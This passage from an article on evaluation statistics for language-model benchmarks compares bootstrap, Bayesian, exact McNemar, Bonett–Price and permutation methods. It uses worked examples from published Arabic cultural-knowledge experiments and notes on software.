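However, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from small samples were also too narrow for a more complicated statistic, the F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags. A simple Bayesian alternative worked much better. It estimates the probabilities of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives together, then calculates F1 from each set of plausible values.

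When no such model is available, a team can at least widen the bootstrap interval, which is known to be too narrow. For averages over k equal-sized clusters, it can multiply the standard deviation of the resampled differences by √(k/(k − 1)) and use a t multiplier with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For other statistics, this is only a rough correction. A short simulation with realistic scores and the planned number of items would show whether the coverage is acceptable.

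Neither study gives a benchmark size above which the bootstrap is safe. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name one because it depends on the data. A benchmark of 300 items with three discordant pairs contains less information about a difference between methods than one of 50 items with 20 discordant pairs.

### Reporting an interval beside an exact test

In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) carefully report results from test sets of 150 to 198 items. They fine-tuned four language models on Arabic cultural material, proverbs or poetry, and tested whether each kind of training improved performance on the others. They ran each test three times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

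For every comparison of idioms and proverbs, they published how many items improved and how many worsened, a paired bootstrap interval from 20,000 resamples, and an exact McNemar p-value. When fewer than ten predictions differed, they relied on the exact test. The table shows three of their results, with the mid-p value and the Bonett–Price interval calculated from the published counts.

| Comparison | Improved / worsened | Bootstrap interval | Exact p | Mid-p | Bonett–Price interval |
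|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 on idioms, first cultural dataset | 5 / 0 | 0.7 to 6.7 | 0.062 | 0.031 | −0.1 to 6.7 |
| Qwen3 on idioms, second cultural dataset | 7 / 1 | 0.7 to 8.0 | 0.070 | 0.039 | −0.1 to 8.0 |
| Fanar on proverbs, second cultural dataset | 2 / 9 | −7.1 to −0.5 | 0.065 | 0.039 | −7.0 to 0.0 |

All three bootstrap intervals exclude zero, but none of the exact tests is significant. The last comparison has 11 changed predictions, so the rule of ten would not have resolved the conflict. Attia and colleagues avoid the problem in their tables by marking a result as significant only when the exact test is significant.

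The evidence is borderline in each case. The exact test is conservative and the mid-p values fall below 0.05, so the exact test doesn't simply prove the bootstrap wrong. A clear report of the first result would be that Qwen3 improved on five of 150 idioms and got worse on none, a gain of 3.3 points (95% Bonett–Price interval −0.1 to 6.7, exact McNemar p = 0.062). Including the counts lets readers see how little data the comparison rests on. The researchers should choose the interval and the test before seeing the results, because here that choice determines which results count as significant.

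Running the test three times doesn't supply independent evidence either. The first result, five improvements and no losses, appeared with two answer orders, but both runs used the same model and the same idioms. For their main conclusions, Attia and colleagues therefore pooled all four models and three orders with a cluster bootstrap that kept all the measurements of an item together. This is a sensible use of resampling because there are at least 150 items to serve as clusters.

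Only one of the eight pooled effects was significant. Training on poetry improved performance on idioms by 2.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.3, p = 0.021). A Bonferroni correction for eight effects would raise the p-value to 0.17, so the result needs confirmation. The interval also doesn't account for variation between training runs, because the three repetitions changed only the order of the answer options.

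### Permutation tests

Permutation tests, such as the one in *CoWriter*, also reuse the observed data, but they keep the items fixed and swap the methods' labels. They test whether the labels matter, while the bootstrap estimates how much the difference between methods would vary.

For single pass/fail answers, the paired permutation test is the same as McNemar's exact test. Swapping the labels on an item changes nothing if both methods gave the same result, so only items where the results differ (discordant pairs) affect the test. In Arawjo's simulations, the two tests had identical false positive rates and power, so running both adds nothing.

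On continuous scores, the permutation test's false positive rate was within 0.1 percentage points of 5% at every size from 20 to 100 items. A bootstrap test's rate was 7.0% at 20 items and 5.5% at 100. The permutation test's power was almost the same as the t-test's, so its main advantage is with very small samples, where a computer can try every possible swap. The permutation test doesn't give a confidence interval by itself.

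When there are too many possible swaps to try, the software tries a random sample of them, which limits how small the p-value can be. With 10,000 random permutations, the smallest possible value is 1/10,001. Chandrahas compared nine language models on a large benchmark, using a label-shuffling test for independent groups with a Holm correction for 36 comparisons. All five significant gaps between neighbouring models had a corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36/10,001. That value reflects the number of permutations, so it doesn't mean the evidence was equally strong in all five cases.

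### Software

Arawjo's *evalstats* takes a spreadsheet with one row for each item-method pair and chooses the interval and test based on the data type and sample size. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. No validation of its intervals for repeated answers to the same item has been published yet, so averaging those answers first is safer.

Bowyer and colleagues' *bayes_evals* calculates their Bayesian intervals, and the general Python library SciPy includes the Wilson interval. The tests in *evalci* are convenient because it can read results directly from two widely used evaluation programs. For single pass/fail answers on a small benchmark, Bonett–Price is a better choice than its bootstrap interval.
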